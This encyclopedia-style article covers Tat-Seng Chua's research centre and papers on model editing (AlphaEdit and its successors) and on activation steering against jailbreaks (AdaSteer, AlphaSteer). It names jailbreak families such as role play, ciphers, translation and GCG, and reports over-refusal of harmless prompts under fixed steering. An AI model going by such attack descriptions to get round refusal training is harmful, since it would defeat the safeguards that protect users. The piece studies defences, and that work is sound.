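# Tat-Seng Chua's research on model editing, safety steering and hallucination in language models

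## Tat-Seng Chua, the NExT centre and the ideas behind the methods

Tat-Seng Chua (蔡达成) is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS). For most of his career he has worked on search, multimedia and recommendation. In the last few years he has also co-written several papers on making language models more reliable and harder to misuse.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The facts it learns in training may be wrong or go out of date, and retraining it is slow and expensive. A model trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes answers them if the user words the prompt cleverly, a trick known as a jailbreak. Models also hallucinate, producing statements that are false or that the text or image they are given does not support. AlphaEdit (2024) changes stored facts directly. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer (2025) push a model towards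 refusal while it processes a suspicious prompt, and other papers train models to identify questions they cannot answer. Teams wrote all of these papers, some of them led by other universities.

Chua earned a first degree in civil engineering and computer science from the University of Leeds in 1979 and a doctorate in computer science there in 1983, according to his staff page at NUS Computing. He was the founding dean of the NUS School of Computing from 1998 to 2000 and now holds its Kwan Im Thong Hood Cho Temple chair. In 2015 he received the technical achievement award of SIGMM, the multimedia group of the Association for Computing Machinery. He has co-founded two companies.

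### The NExT centre

Chua co-directs NExT, a research centre that began with work on search rather than AI safety. NUS and Tsinghua University in Beijing launched it in July 2010 as the NUS-Tsinghua Extreme Search Centre, headed by Chua and Tsinghua's Sun Maosong. A Singapore government programme provided 10 million Singapore dollars over five years. "Extreme search" meant finding what web search engines did not index, such as readings from thousands of live sensors or the latest posts on forums and blogs. The launch announcement, IMDA's *NUS Partners Tsinghua University to Set Up New Centre* (2010), lists traffic monitoring and summaries of public sentiment as likely uses.

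A further grant of 12 million Singapore dollars, for 2015 to 2018, paid for a project called NExT++, a name the centre still uses. Most of the papers from those years on Chua's staff page are about recommendation and images. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017), for example, used a neural network to predict what a person will like from the recorded choices of many people. The centre's news was still about this kind of work in November 2020, when NUS Computing (2020) announced a best paper award for Chua at the ACM Multimedia conference.

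Chua came to language models through search and recommendation. A search system built on a language model writes its own answer instead of pointing to a page, as older systems did, so it can get facts wrong itself. *A Survey of Generative Search and Recommendation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024), with Chua as last author, reviewed this change in both fields. The staff page lists two other 2024 papers that are part of the same move to language models. NExT-GPT is a model that takes in and produces several media as well as text, and RLHF-V used detailed human corrections to make image-reading models more trustworthy. AlphaEdit followed at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Chua's current grant, 4.9 million Singapore dollars for 2025 to 2028, is for "trustworthy multimodal foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that handle images and sound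 as well as text.

The NExT Research Centre now lists "AI Safety: From RL to Model Edit and Guardrail" as the first of its six aims, according to a copy of its home page. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and a guardrail is a mechanism that stops harmful requests or outputs. Personalisation and recommendation, once the core of the work, are fifth on the list.

It is harder to judge how much of the centre's activity this covers. Its workshop in Singapore in April 2026 had "Responsible AI" as its theme. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua–NUS–Southampton Centre for Extreme Search (NExT++) holds 12th workshop on responsible AI* reports nearly 170 participants from seven countries, and its title shows that the University of Southampton is now a third partner. But in the programme on NExT's *Responsible AI* page, the session of that name takes up only one morning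 of the two days. The rest of the workshop covered AI agents, health care, search and robots, though a few of the talks on agents dealt with auditing models or with safety that drifts during further training.

Before the workshop, Chua and Wendy Hall of Southampton organised a four-day "sandpit", an intensive meeting at which researchers draft joint proposals. It brought together 18 researchers from Britain and Singapore, according to NUS FinTech Lab's *Advancing Responsible AI Through UK–Singapore Research Collaboration* (2026). Their subject was AI assurance, which means checking that a system meets agreed standards, and how to do it across different cultures and legal systems. This is quite different from the mathematics of AlphaEdit. NExT uses "responsible AI" as a broad label, and the technical safety papers are one part of the work it covers.

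### Whose work the papers are

Chua is the last of eight authors on *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024). Junfeng Fang and Houcheng Jiang are equal first authors, and the corresponding authors are Xiang Wang and Xiangnan He of the University of Science and Technology of China. On *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2025), Chua is second to last of eleven authors. Eight of the eleven are affiliated with the Harbin Institute of Technology, and all the contact addresses are there.

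In computer science papers, the first authors have usually done most of the hands-on work, and the last author is usually a senior academic who supervised or supported it. This is only a convention, and readers cannot tell from an author list who had the central idea, who wrote the code, or how much a senior author reshaped the argument.

The university's publicity gives Chua more credit than the author list supports. AlphaEdit won one of three Outstanding Paper Awards at ICLR, out of more than 3,600 accepted papers, and NUS Computing's *Prof Chua Tat Seng Receives Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025* calls it "his paper". A longer NUS Computing feature, *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects* (2025), says Chua developed the method "in collaboration with" the researchers in China, although both corresponding authors are based there. Universities commonly write about their professors this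 way, and neither piece is evidence of who did what.

The number of papers is another reason for caution. By September 2024 dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed 200 journal papers and 536 conference papers under Chua's name, 57 of them for 2024. These figures are approximate because dblp has not tied the name to a confirmed person, but it is still hard to believe that anyone was closely involved in 57 papers in nine months.

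The author lists show that Chua's collaborations have lasted. Xiangnan He was first author of *Neural Collaborative Filtering* in 2017, and Xiang Wang was first author of two more recommendation papers in 2019, all three with Chua as last author. The same two researchers are AlphaEdit's corresponding authors. Lizi Liao, second author of the 2017 paper, took a doctorate under Chua and now runs a group at Singapore Management University, according to Liao's own page. The Harbin connection also predates AdaSteer, as five of that paper's authors wrote with Chua in May 2024 about repairing a model's safety training.

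These collaborators have their own research programmes. Wang lectured in October 2025 on the security risks of large models and the limits of existing alignment methods, according to Hefei University of Technology's *Academic Report Notices* (2025). The public record does not show whether Chua drew former colleagues into safety research or they drew him in.

### What Chua has said about trust and safety

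The best evidence of Chua's own views is his keynote at the 2023 ACM RecSys conference on recommender systems. SIGIR Forum (2023), a newsletter for search researchers, published an extended abstract of the talk under his name alone, so it is a better guide to his thinking than a paper with eight or eleven authors. In the keynote's abstract, Chua put trust first among the obstacles to wide use of language models in search. He argued that users should expect mistakes because the training data vary in quality and the models may lack specialist knowledge. He proposed "both external and self-evaluation techniques", meaning checks from outside the model and the model's own assessment of its answers. He also wanted systems to combine generated content with freshly retrieved information, especially in finance and health care.

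According to a listener's undated notes on a talk with the same title, *Towards Generative Search and Recommendation*, models made errors in at least 20 to 30 per cent of answers, particularly in specialist fields. The notes are second-hand and give no test behind the figure, so it is best read as a rough impression of the models of that time. They also list trust in models, auditing models and keeping a human in the loop as work that universities could still do.

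The practical worry in both sources is whether a person can rely on the answer. Neither discusses large-scale harm or AI systems that pursue their own goals. According to the 2025 NUS feature, AlphaEdit's researchers see uses for their mathematics in aligning models with human values and improving safety, but the feature does not quote Chua. Chua and Sun gave opening remarks at the 2026 workshop, but the call for stronger risk governance that Tsinghua University reported came from Hall. A limited search in English and Chinese found no statement by Chua on extinction risk, regulation or a pause in AI development. This does not indicate his position on any of them.

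### Weights, activations and the null space

The editing and steering methods intervene at different places in a model. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and keeps. An edit to the weights is permanent and applies to every later prompt. An activation is a vector, a list of numbers, that the model computes at one of its layers while it reads a particular input. Activation steering adds a second vector to it:

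$$h' = h + \lambda d$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $d$ is a direction associated with some behaviour, such as refusing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. Researchers usually find $d$ by taking the average activation on examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average on examples that do not. Steering doesn't change the weights, so it has to be applied to each input. This is inconvenient, but it allows the strength to vary from one prompt to the next.

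Editing depends on a particular reading of what the weights do. Each layer of a language model contains a block called a feed-forward network. The block multiplies the vector it receives by one weight matrix, passes the result through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies it by a second weight matrix, $W$. Fang and colleagues, like most researchers who edit models, treat $W$ as a store of keys and values. The key $k$ is the vector that enters $W$, and it stands for a subject and a relation, say "the latest Olympic Games" and "took place in". The value $v$ is the vector that comes out, and it stands for the stored fact, "Paris". In symbols,

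$$Wk = v$$

To change the fact, an editor searches for a matrix $\Delta$ such that $(W + \Delta)k$ gives the new value. $W$ uses the same entries for many keys rather than storing each fact separately, so a $\Delta$ chosen for one key will also shift the output for others.

One way to limit this is to use the null space of a set of vectors, which consists of the directions orthogonal (at right angles) to every vector in the set. Changing $W$ only along those directions leaves the outputs for the set unchanged.

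Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Suppose that the only key to protect is $(1,0)$. The directions orthogonal to it are $(0,1)$ and its multiples. The projection matrix $P$ strips away everything outside the null space, which in this case means that it keeps the second coordinate and sets the first to zero:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

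Now take a proposed change and its projected version:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 7 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 7 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding $\Delta$ directly to $W$ would shift the output for the protected key by $(4,2)$ and damage that fact, while adding $\Delta P$ leaves that output unchanged. $\Delta P$ still shifts the output for the key $(1,1)$ by $(7,5)$, so a new fact can be written there. No projected edit, however large, can change the output for the key $(3,0)$, because it points the same way as the protected key. In any number of dimensions, the more a new fact's key overlaps with the protected keys, the less of it remains after projection for an edit to use.

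A real model's keys have thousands of coordinates, and nobody has a full list of what the model knows. Fang and colleagues follow the usual practice of taking 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as a sample and stacking their keys as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. The requirement is then $\Delta P K_0 = 0$. Working with $K_0$ directly would be costly, so they compute $K_0 K_0^T$, a much smaller square matrix with the same null space, and find its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. The eigenvalue of each one measures how heavily the protected keys use that direction. They discard the directions in use, put the remaining eigenvectors side by side in a matrix $\hat{U}$, and set

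$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^T$$

In the two-dimensional example, the formula drops $(1,0)$, which has eigenvalue 1, keeps $(0,1)$, which has eigenvalue 0, and gives the same $P$ as before. Since $P$ depends only on the protected keys, it can be calculated once and reused for every later edit. AlphaSteer applies the same technique to activations, to steer harmful prompts while leaving ordinary ones alone.

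With real data the eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues keep every direction whose eigenvalue is no higher than 0.01. The protected keys still have small components along these directions, so an edit can disturb them slightly. The NUS feature's claim that the projection "leaves everything else untouched" therefore holds for the two-dimensional example but not exactly for a real model. A stricter cut-off would protect the keys better but shrink the null space, leaving less room for new facts.

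## AlphaEdit: changing stored facts while protecting others

AlphaEdit is a locate-then-edit method, which finds the layers where a model stores a fact and changes the weights there. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed two earlier methods of this kind. ROME (2022) changes one fact at a time, while MEMIT (2023) changes many at once and spreads the change over several layers.

To locate a fact, researchers give the model a prompt about it, add random noise to the activations, and then restore the original activations piece by piece. They edit the layers where this brings back the original answer. In LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, Fang and colleagues edit layers 4 to 8. To find the new value, the vector that should come out of the weight matrix $W$, they start from the old value and adjust it in small steps until the model gives the desired answer. They then have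 to change $W$ so that the fact's key produces this value.

### From a weighted sum to a projection

Let $K_1$ hold the keys of the facts to change and $V_1$ their new values, and let $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the keys and values of the facts to protect. MEMIT looks for the update $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda\,\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

The left-hand term is the error on the new facts, the right-hand term is the damage to the protected ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the damage. Fang and colleagues argue that earlier methods gave too much weight to the new facts. The damage from one batch of edits may be small, but in sequential editing it builds up until the model forgets facts and can no longer write coherent sentences.

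Their solution is to replace $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$, where $P$ is the projection matrix built from the 100,000 Wikipedia facts. If $P$ removed every trace of the protected keys, the right-hand term could never change, so they drop it. They add two other terms:

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

The term $\|\Delta P\|^2$ keeps the update small. $K_p$ holds the keys of facts changed in earlier batches, which need their own term because $P$ covers only the original knowledge. The update that minimises this sum is

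$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^T P\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

Here $R = V_1 - WK_1$ is the difference between the desired outputs and the model's current ones. If the model already has the fact right, $R$ is zero and nothing changes. The factor $K_1^TP$ points the update along the part of each new key that lies in the null space. Inside the bracket, the term $K_1K_1^TP$ accounts for the new keys' lengths and overlap, and $K_pK_p^TP$ reduces changes along directions that earlier edits use. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the size penalty and guarantees that the inverse exists.

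AlphaEdit's solution replaces the $K_0K_0^T$ in MEMIT's with $I$ and introduces $P$. The change is so small that Fang and colleagues describe their method as one extra line of code. AlphaEdit is also nearly as fast, taking 223.24 seconds for a batch of 100 edits to LLaMA3-8B, compared with 222.51 for MEMIT.

### A worked example

Suppose $W$ is the single row $[2\;\;3]$. The protected key $(1,0)$ gives the output 2. The new key $(1,1)$ gives 5, and the edit should raise this to 9, so $R = 4$. The smallest update that does so is $[2\;\;2]$, which turns $W$ into $[4\;\;5]$. The new key now gives 9, but the protected output has also changed, from 2 to 4.

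With AlphaEdit, $P$ keeps only the second coordinate. There are no earlier edits, so the $K_p$ term disappears and the formula becomes

$$\Delta = 4\,[0\;\;1]\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = [0\;\;2]$$

$W$ becomes $[2\;\;5]$. The protected output stays at 2, and the new output rises from 5 to 7. It does not reach 9 because the formula penalizes the size of the update. Without this penalty, the update would be $[0\;\;4]$ and the output would be exactly 9. For a new key parallel to the protected one, $K_1^TP$ is zero, so the update is zero too.

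MEMIT's weighted sum also gives $[0\;\;4]$ here, for any positive $\lambda$, because in two dimensions an update can fit one new key without changing the output for one protected key. The projection makes a difference when the protected keys leave no direction completely free, but its guarantee is also weaker then. If we add a second protected key, $(0, 0.1)$, its direction has an eigenvalue of 0.01, just within the cut-off, so $P$ stays the same and AlphaEdit treats the direction as free. The update $[0\;\;2]$ then changes that key's output from 0.3 to 0.5.

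### Results after 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues changed 2,000 facts in batches of 100. The edits in their main test set, CounterFact, are deliberately false. One edit places Acolman, a municipality in Mexico, in Poland, and the model is then tested on whether it still places Guadalajara in Mexico. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and generalization is the same share for rephrased prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as Guadalajara, for which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. Because each score compares two answers, random guessing would score about 50%.

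| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | none | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| | MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |
| GPT-J (6B) | none | 16.22 | 18.56 | 83.11 |
| | MEMIT | 98.55 | 95.50 | 63.64 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 |
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | none | 22.23 | 24.34 | 78.53 |
| | MEMIT | 94.70 | 85.82 | 60.50 |
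| | AlphaEdit | 99.50 | 93.95 | 66.39 |

AlphaEdit's lead in efficacy is 33 points on LLaMA3-8B but barely one point on GPT-J, where MEMIT already worked, so the average improvement of 36.7 per cent in the paper's abstract is a poor guide to any one model. Fang and colleagues report an efficacy gain of 32.85 over the "best baseline" on LLaMA3-8B, which is RECT, a method that discards the smallest changes in each update. Ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than RECT, at 83.33, but left the model writing very repetitive text.

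On six tests of general language ability, LLaMA3-8B kept its original scores through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while its scores fell towards zero after about 2,000 edits with the other methods. But edited models did not reason well with the new facts. On MQuAKE, a set of questions whose answers depend on an edited fact plus at least one other, AlphaEdit scored 5.03 on GPT-J, against MEMIT's 3.35, and 9.14 when the model reasoned step by step. In one sample, after an edit that moved Lower Assam to Romania, the model wrote fluent travel advice but wrongly named Bari as the Romanian capital.

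The committee that gave AlphaEdit its ICLR award started with 36 papers that area chairs had recommended or reviewers had scored exceptionally high (ICLR, 2025). It ranked the finalists on factors such as theoretical insight, practical impact, writing and experimental rigour.

### Why the proof does not protect everything

Even with AlphaEdit, specificity on LLaMA3-8B fell by more than 21 points. The proof covers only facts in the Wikipedia sample, which may not include Guadalajara's location. Edits are also especially likely to disturb neighbouring facts, because their keys probably resemble the edited fact's key. Fang and colleagues' figures suggest that the sample's size matters. When they used only a tenth of it, specificity on LLaMA3-8B fell from 67.88 to 56.12, while efficacy fell only to 95.21.

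The sampled facts are not completely safe either, because AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured the resulting damage, which they call knowledge leakage,

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|$$

with $\Delta$ as the sum of all updates so far. Over 2,000 single edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and was often greater than MEMIT's. This makes sense, since leakage is what MEMIT's right-hand term penalises and AlphaEdit has dropped that term.

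### The 2026 reproduction and longer runs

Two independent researchers, Suresh and Hariharan, reran the official code in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026). At 2,000 edits, their scores for efficacy, generalization and specificity were within about two points of the published ones on all three original models.

Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the published scores on two measures of the text that edited models generate. Fluency, which penalises repetition, was 8 to 15 per cent lower than published. Consistency, which compares the text with a Wikipedia article about the new answer, was lower by a factor of roughly 3 to 10. Editing cannot be the whole cause, because the unedited LLaMA3-8B scored 3.55 on consistency in their tests and 24.14 in the original paper. They suspect the released text-generation function, which can misalign prompts of different lengths. Replacing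 it brought the unedited models closer to the published scores, but the edited models still generated incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the remaining problem comes from the code or the editing.

On newer models, efficacy was 99.80 for Qwen2.5-3B, with only a small loss of specificity, but 48.85 for Phi-3 and 45.25 for Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the models' architectures may explain the low scores. Phi-3 combines weight matrices that the code is written to find separately. Gemma-2 rescales the output of the feed-forward block, so a change to $W$ no longer has the simple additive effect that AlphaEdit relies on. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence against AlphaEdit because the unedited model already scored 46.35, which means it could hardly distinguish true answers from false ones in this set-up, even though Suresh and Hariharan judged their evaluation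 code sound.

They also continued to 10,000 edits, well past the original limit of 3,000. Efficacy on CounterFact was as follows:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |

After 5,000 edits, all four models did no better than guessing. GPT-J's return to 97.83 is strange because the standard error is consistent with a test on all 10,000 edits, so the model would have had to regain thousands of facts it seemed to have lost. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact.

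Other work makes it more likely that the result at 5,000 edits is an artefact, at least for the two GPT models. Liu, Liu and Li counted an edit only if the new answer was the model's top choice, a stricter test on which a ruined model scores 0 instead of about 50. They still measured 95.9 for AlphaEdit on GPT-J after 5,000 edits. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) report 97.08 on GPT2-XL, also after 5,000 edits. These experiments used different batch sizes, so they are not exact repeats.

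The collapse of LLaMA3-8B is better supported. On CounterFact, Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's efficacy on this model was 0 at both 5,000 and 10,000 edits. MEMIT still scored 87.1 at 5,000 edits, although the original results ranked AlphaEdit above it. Liu and colleagues edited one fact at a time instead of 100, which may explain some of the difference.

LLaMA3-8B also lost general ability in the reproduction. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by the 10,000th edit. XSTest mixes unsafe requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. The model's score on it held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, although the edits had nothing to do with refusing. The combined score does not show whether the model began to answer unsafe requests or refuse harmless ones, but anyone who edits a model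 heavily would need to test its refusals again.

### Attempts at repair

BetaEdit restores the penalty that AlphaEdit removed. It also recomputes $P$ every 1,000 edits, so that the projection covers the keys of earlier edits as well as the original keys. After 10,000 single edits to LLaMA3-8B, BetaEdit scored 73.2 for efficacy on CounterFact and 57.4 per cent on MMLU, while AlphaEdit had collapsed. But specificity on the stricter test had still fallen from 21.8 to 10.2, so the repair is only partial. Extending the projection to earlier edits also kept MEMIT and two related methods working at 10,000 edits, so it works without the rest of AlphaEdit.

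Lyu and colleagues had already tried a projection that adapts after each batch of edits in *EvoEdit* (2025). They found that AlphaEdit's fixed $P$ leaves the keys of earlier edits more exposed by several orders of magnitude. They also store the projection in a compact form, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the keys instead of its cube. Another add-on, SPHERE, raised efficacy by an average of 24.19 per cent over the best competing method, according to *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025). Its tests ran to 15,000 edits on LLaMA3-8B but stopped at 5,000 on Qwen2.5-7B, because beyond that every method left the model worse than before editing.

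In *LOKI* (2026), Eskandar and colleagues use the null space of the model's own weights instead of the Wikipedia sample, so they need no list of facts to protect. They choose the layer separately for each edit, and report gains of up to 14 per cent over existing methods.

Sugawara and Okada studied how parties such as hospitals or banks could edit a shared model without revealing their edits. An existing method, CollabEdit, can merge such updates. Each AlphaEdit update has the form $DP$, so $DPK_0 = 0$ when the null space is exact. But CollabEdit multiplies each update by another matrix $M$, giving $DPMK_0$, and $M$ can turn protected keys into directions that $P$ does not remove. With 5,000 edits split among ten parties on GPT2-XL, efficacy fell from 97.08 to 79.69 and specificity from 64.43 to 60.24. FedAlphaEdit changes the merge to match AlphaEdit's formula. In theory, it gives the same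 result as editing everything in one place, provided that each party computes its update in a single step from the same model, and in practice it came close.

### AnyEdit and longer passages

Chua is also the last of eight authors on *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), five of whom worked on AlphaEdit. Jiang, Fang and Wang also worked on *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing* and *Reinforced Lifelong Editing*, but Chua did not.

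AnyEdit extends editing from short facts to passages such as poems, code and mathematical derivations. AlphaEdit and MEMIT change the model's activation at a single token (a word or piece of a word). Jiang and colleagues found that this fails for answers longer than about 100 tokens. The influence of one token fades as the answer gets longer. Code and mathematics are harder still, because the unedited model gives the desired text such a low probability that one change cannot make it the most likely output.

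AnyEdit splits the desired text into chunks, either at fixed intervals or at the ends of sentences. It gives the model the prompt and the earlier chunks, then adjusts the activation at the last token of this input until the next chunk becomes the most likely continuation. After repeating this for every chunk, it updates the weights with the same kind of least-squares formula as earlier methods, so it can extend AlphaEdit or MEMIT.

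Jiang and colleagues tested it on existing datasets of long answers and on a new one, EditEverything. Entries in EditEverything are up to 458 tokens long and cover subjects including news, code and biochemistry. They report an average improvement of 21.5 per cent over other methods. The scores measure how closely the output resembles the target in wording and meaning, so a derivation with one wrong symbol could still score well.

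Later papers criticise where AnyEdit makes its changes. In *AnyEdit++*, Tian, He and colleagues (2026) object that fixed-length chunks cut across a text's logical structure, and they place the boundaries where the content shifts unexpectedly. The objection applies less to AnyEdit's option of splitting by sentence. In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the last token of a chunk is often a poor place to edit, wherever the boundaries fall. Its key blends so much of the preceding text that it lies near the average of all keys, so changing its output disturbs the outputs of many other keys.

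The BetaEdit experiments support this. When Liu, Liu and Li edited short facts at the last token of the prompt, efficacy on LLaMA3-8B after 300 edits was 54.7, compared with 96.8 when they edited at the subject's name, because many different prompts end in words such as "is". ManiEdit picks tokens with more distinctive keys and, like BetaEdit, restores a weighted penalty for disturbing the original knowledge. After 500 long edits in sequence, it kept the model's general ability within 1 to 2 per cent of the original on most tasks, while every method it was compared with collapsed within 100 to 200 edits.

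## Steering a model towards refusing harmful requests

The simplest way to make a model refuse more is to add the refusal direction to its activations at a fixed strength. In AlphaSteer's experiments, doing this for every prompt made LLaMA-3.1-8B resist every jailbreak tested, but its utility score, which measures how well it handles harmless tasks, fell from 67.1 to 29.1. This method pushes the model towards refusal as strongly on a cooking question as on a request to write malware, so the model starts refusing both.

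AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adapt the steering to each prompt. AdaSteer sets the steering strength according to the activation's position along two directions. AlphaSteer computes the steering vector by multiplying the activation by a matrix, chosen so that the result is close to zero for harmless prompts.

### AdaSteer's two directions

Zhao and colleagues presented AdaSteer at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2025. They start from harmful requests with no jailbreak added. A safety-trained model refuses most of these but answers a few. At each layer, the refusal direction $d_r$ is the average activation on the refused requests minus the average on the answered ones. The harmfulness direction $d_h$ uses only prompts that the model answers. It is the average activation on harmless prompts minus the average on harmful ones, so it points towards harmlessness despite its name.

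The method needs very few examples. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues used 15 harmful requests that the model had answered, compared with 13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 5 for Gemma-2-9B, with equal numbers of refused requests and harmless prompts.

If $\mu$ is the average activation on the answered harmful requests, a prompt with activation $h$ has the positions

$$p_r = (h-\mu)\cdot d_r, \qquad p_h = (h-\mu)\cdot d_h$$

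The paper states two "laws" about these positions. Under the Rejection Law, the further a prompt lies against the refusal direction, the harder one must push to make the model refuse. Under the Harmfulness Law, jailbreaks lie further towards the harmful side than harmless prompts do, so a prompt on the harmless side can safely receive a push towards compliance. AdaSteer adds both pushes:

$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_r + \lambda_c v_c$$

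Here $v_r$ is the refusal direction and $v_c$ is a compliance vector. To set $\lambda_r$, the researchers took harmful requests that the model answers, increased the steering until it refused, and fitted a curve to the positions and strengths. They set $\lambda_c$ the same way, using harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. They call the fit logistic regression, but the printed formula is a straight line, $\lambda = wp + b$, cut off at an upper and a lower limit.

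These are the average values on LLaMA-3.1-8B for three kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | $p_r$ | $\lambda_r$ | $p_h$ | $\lambda_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (fluent jailbreaks found by automated search) | −74.84 | 0.22 | −17.36 | 0.03 |
| GCG (requests with an optimised string attached) | −26.36 | 0.08 | −17.01 | 0.01 |
| XSTest (harmless requests that sound dangerous) | −40.65 | 0.08 | 18.36 | 0.32 |

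On LLaMA, the fitted line for the refusal coefficient $\lambda_r$ is $-0.02\,p_r - 1.2$, with limits of 0.08 and 0.22. The line gives 0.30 for the average AutoDAN prompt, which the upper limit cuts to 0.22, and −0.39 for the average XSTest prompt, which the lower limit raises to 0.08. The coefficient varies with $p_r$ only when $p_r$ is between −71 and −64, so it works much like a switch between the two limits.

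GCG and XSTest prompts get the same refusal coefficient and differ only in their compliance coefficient, $\lambda_c$, which is why AdaSteer needs the harmfulness direction. The printed settings don't fully explain the XSTest value, because they cap $\lambda_c$ at 0.25 and the table gives 0.32.

There is a bigger puzzle in the formula for the compliance vector:

$$v_c = d_r\, d_r^T d_h$$

The product $d_r^T d_h$ is a single number, so $v_c$ is a multiple of the refusal direction. If the experiments used this formula, AdaSteer measures each prompt along two directions but steers it along only one, and compliance steering cancels some of the refusal steering. That could still work well, since the harmfulness direction would help determine how much to cancel. But the method would be simpler than the paper's description of steering along two directions suggests.

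### How well AdaSteer works

The tests used seven types of jailbreak, including role play, ciphers and translation into languages with little training data. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was an explicit refusal. Compliance is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model fully answered, averaged over XSTest and a similar set called OKTest. The win rate compares the steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the original model's, so 50 means no change.

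| Model | Defence success, before → after | Best competing method | Compliance, before → after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38.14 → 91.86 | 79.86 | 94.40 → 97.85 | 50.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.43 → 91.71 | 69.57 | 95.00 → 91.10 | 48.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.29 → 85.86 | 79.00 | 86.25 → 92.80 | 48.28 |

The starting average printed for LLaMA does not match the seven scores in its row, which average 44.6. It would be correct if the score for the translation attack were 22 instead of 67, so either the average or that score is probably wrong. AdaSteer's gain is large whichever number is wrong.

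ROSE came closest of the competing methods on LLaMA, but its win rate of 2.80 makes it useless in practice. Other steering methods kept the model usable but blocked fewer attacks. AdaSteer scored 100 in only 4 of the 21 cases in Zhao and colleagues' table, although they say it achieves near-complete resistance, with a score of 100, "in most cases". On Gemma-2, the score against GCG fell from 90 to 86. The gains on ciphers are more impressive. All three undefended models failed every time, and AdaSteer raised their scores to between 75 and 88.

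On LLaMA, removing the refusal vector cut defence success to 39.57. Removing the compliance vector instead left defence success almost unchanged at 91.57 but lowered compliance to 74.35. The researchers also tried replacing the compliance vector with a reversed refusal vector. If the printed formula is right, this changes only how strongly the model is steered at each layer, and the results were indeed fairly close to those of the full method. On Gemma-2, the replacement scored higher than the full method on both defence (91.43) and compliance (96.60), though its win rate was about two points lower.

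Qwen2.5 is the exception on compliance. Almost all of the loss came from OKTest, where compliance fell from 94.0 to 87.0 per cent. (One table in the paper lists the 87.0 under XSTest, but 87 per cent of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts is not a whole number.) The positions of the prompts may explain this. On this model, six of the seven jailbreak types lie further towards the supposedly harmless side than the harmless prompts do, the reverse of the Harmfulness Law. The fitted line slopes the other way to compensate, but the two groups lie close together. The harmless prompts in XSTest and OKTest also received a stronger push towards refusal (0.13 to 0.16) than the GCG jailbreaks did (0.09). AdaSteer still blocks most attacks on Qwen2.5, but that is due to tuning for this model. Since one of the three models reverses the pattern, "law" is too strong a word for it.

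AdaSteer also helped smaller and larger versions of Qwen2.5. Defence success rose from 23.86 to 80.29 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 59.57 to 93.71 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

### AlphaSteer's matrix

AlphaSteer replaces AdaSteer's two measurements and two fitted lines with one learned matrix $\Delta$ at each steered layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The push $\Delta h$ should vanish for harmless prompts and equal the refusal vector $r$ for harmful ones, as *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of such interventions, describes it. To get the first property, the developers collect activations on harmless prompts and build the projection matrix $P$ for their null space, as AlphaEdit does for the keys of protected facts. To get the second, they set $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ and choose $\tilde\Delta$ to minimise

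$$\|\tilde\Delta P H_m - r\mathbf{1}^T\|^2 + \alpha\|\tilde\Delta P\|^2$$

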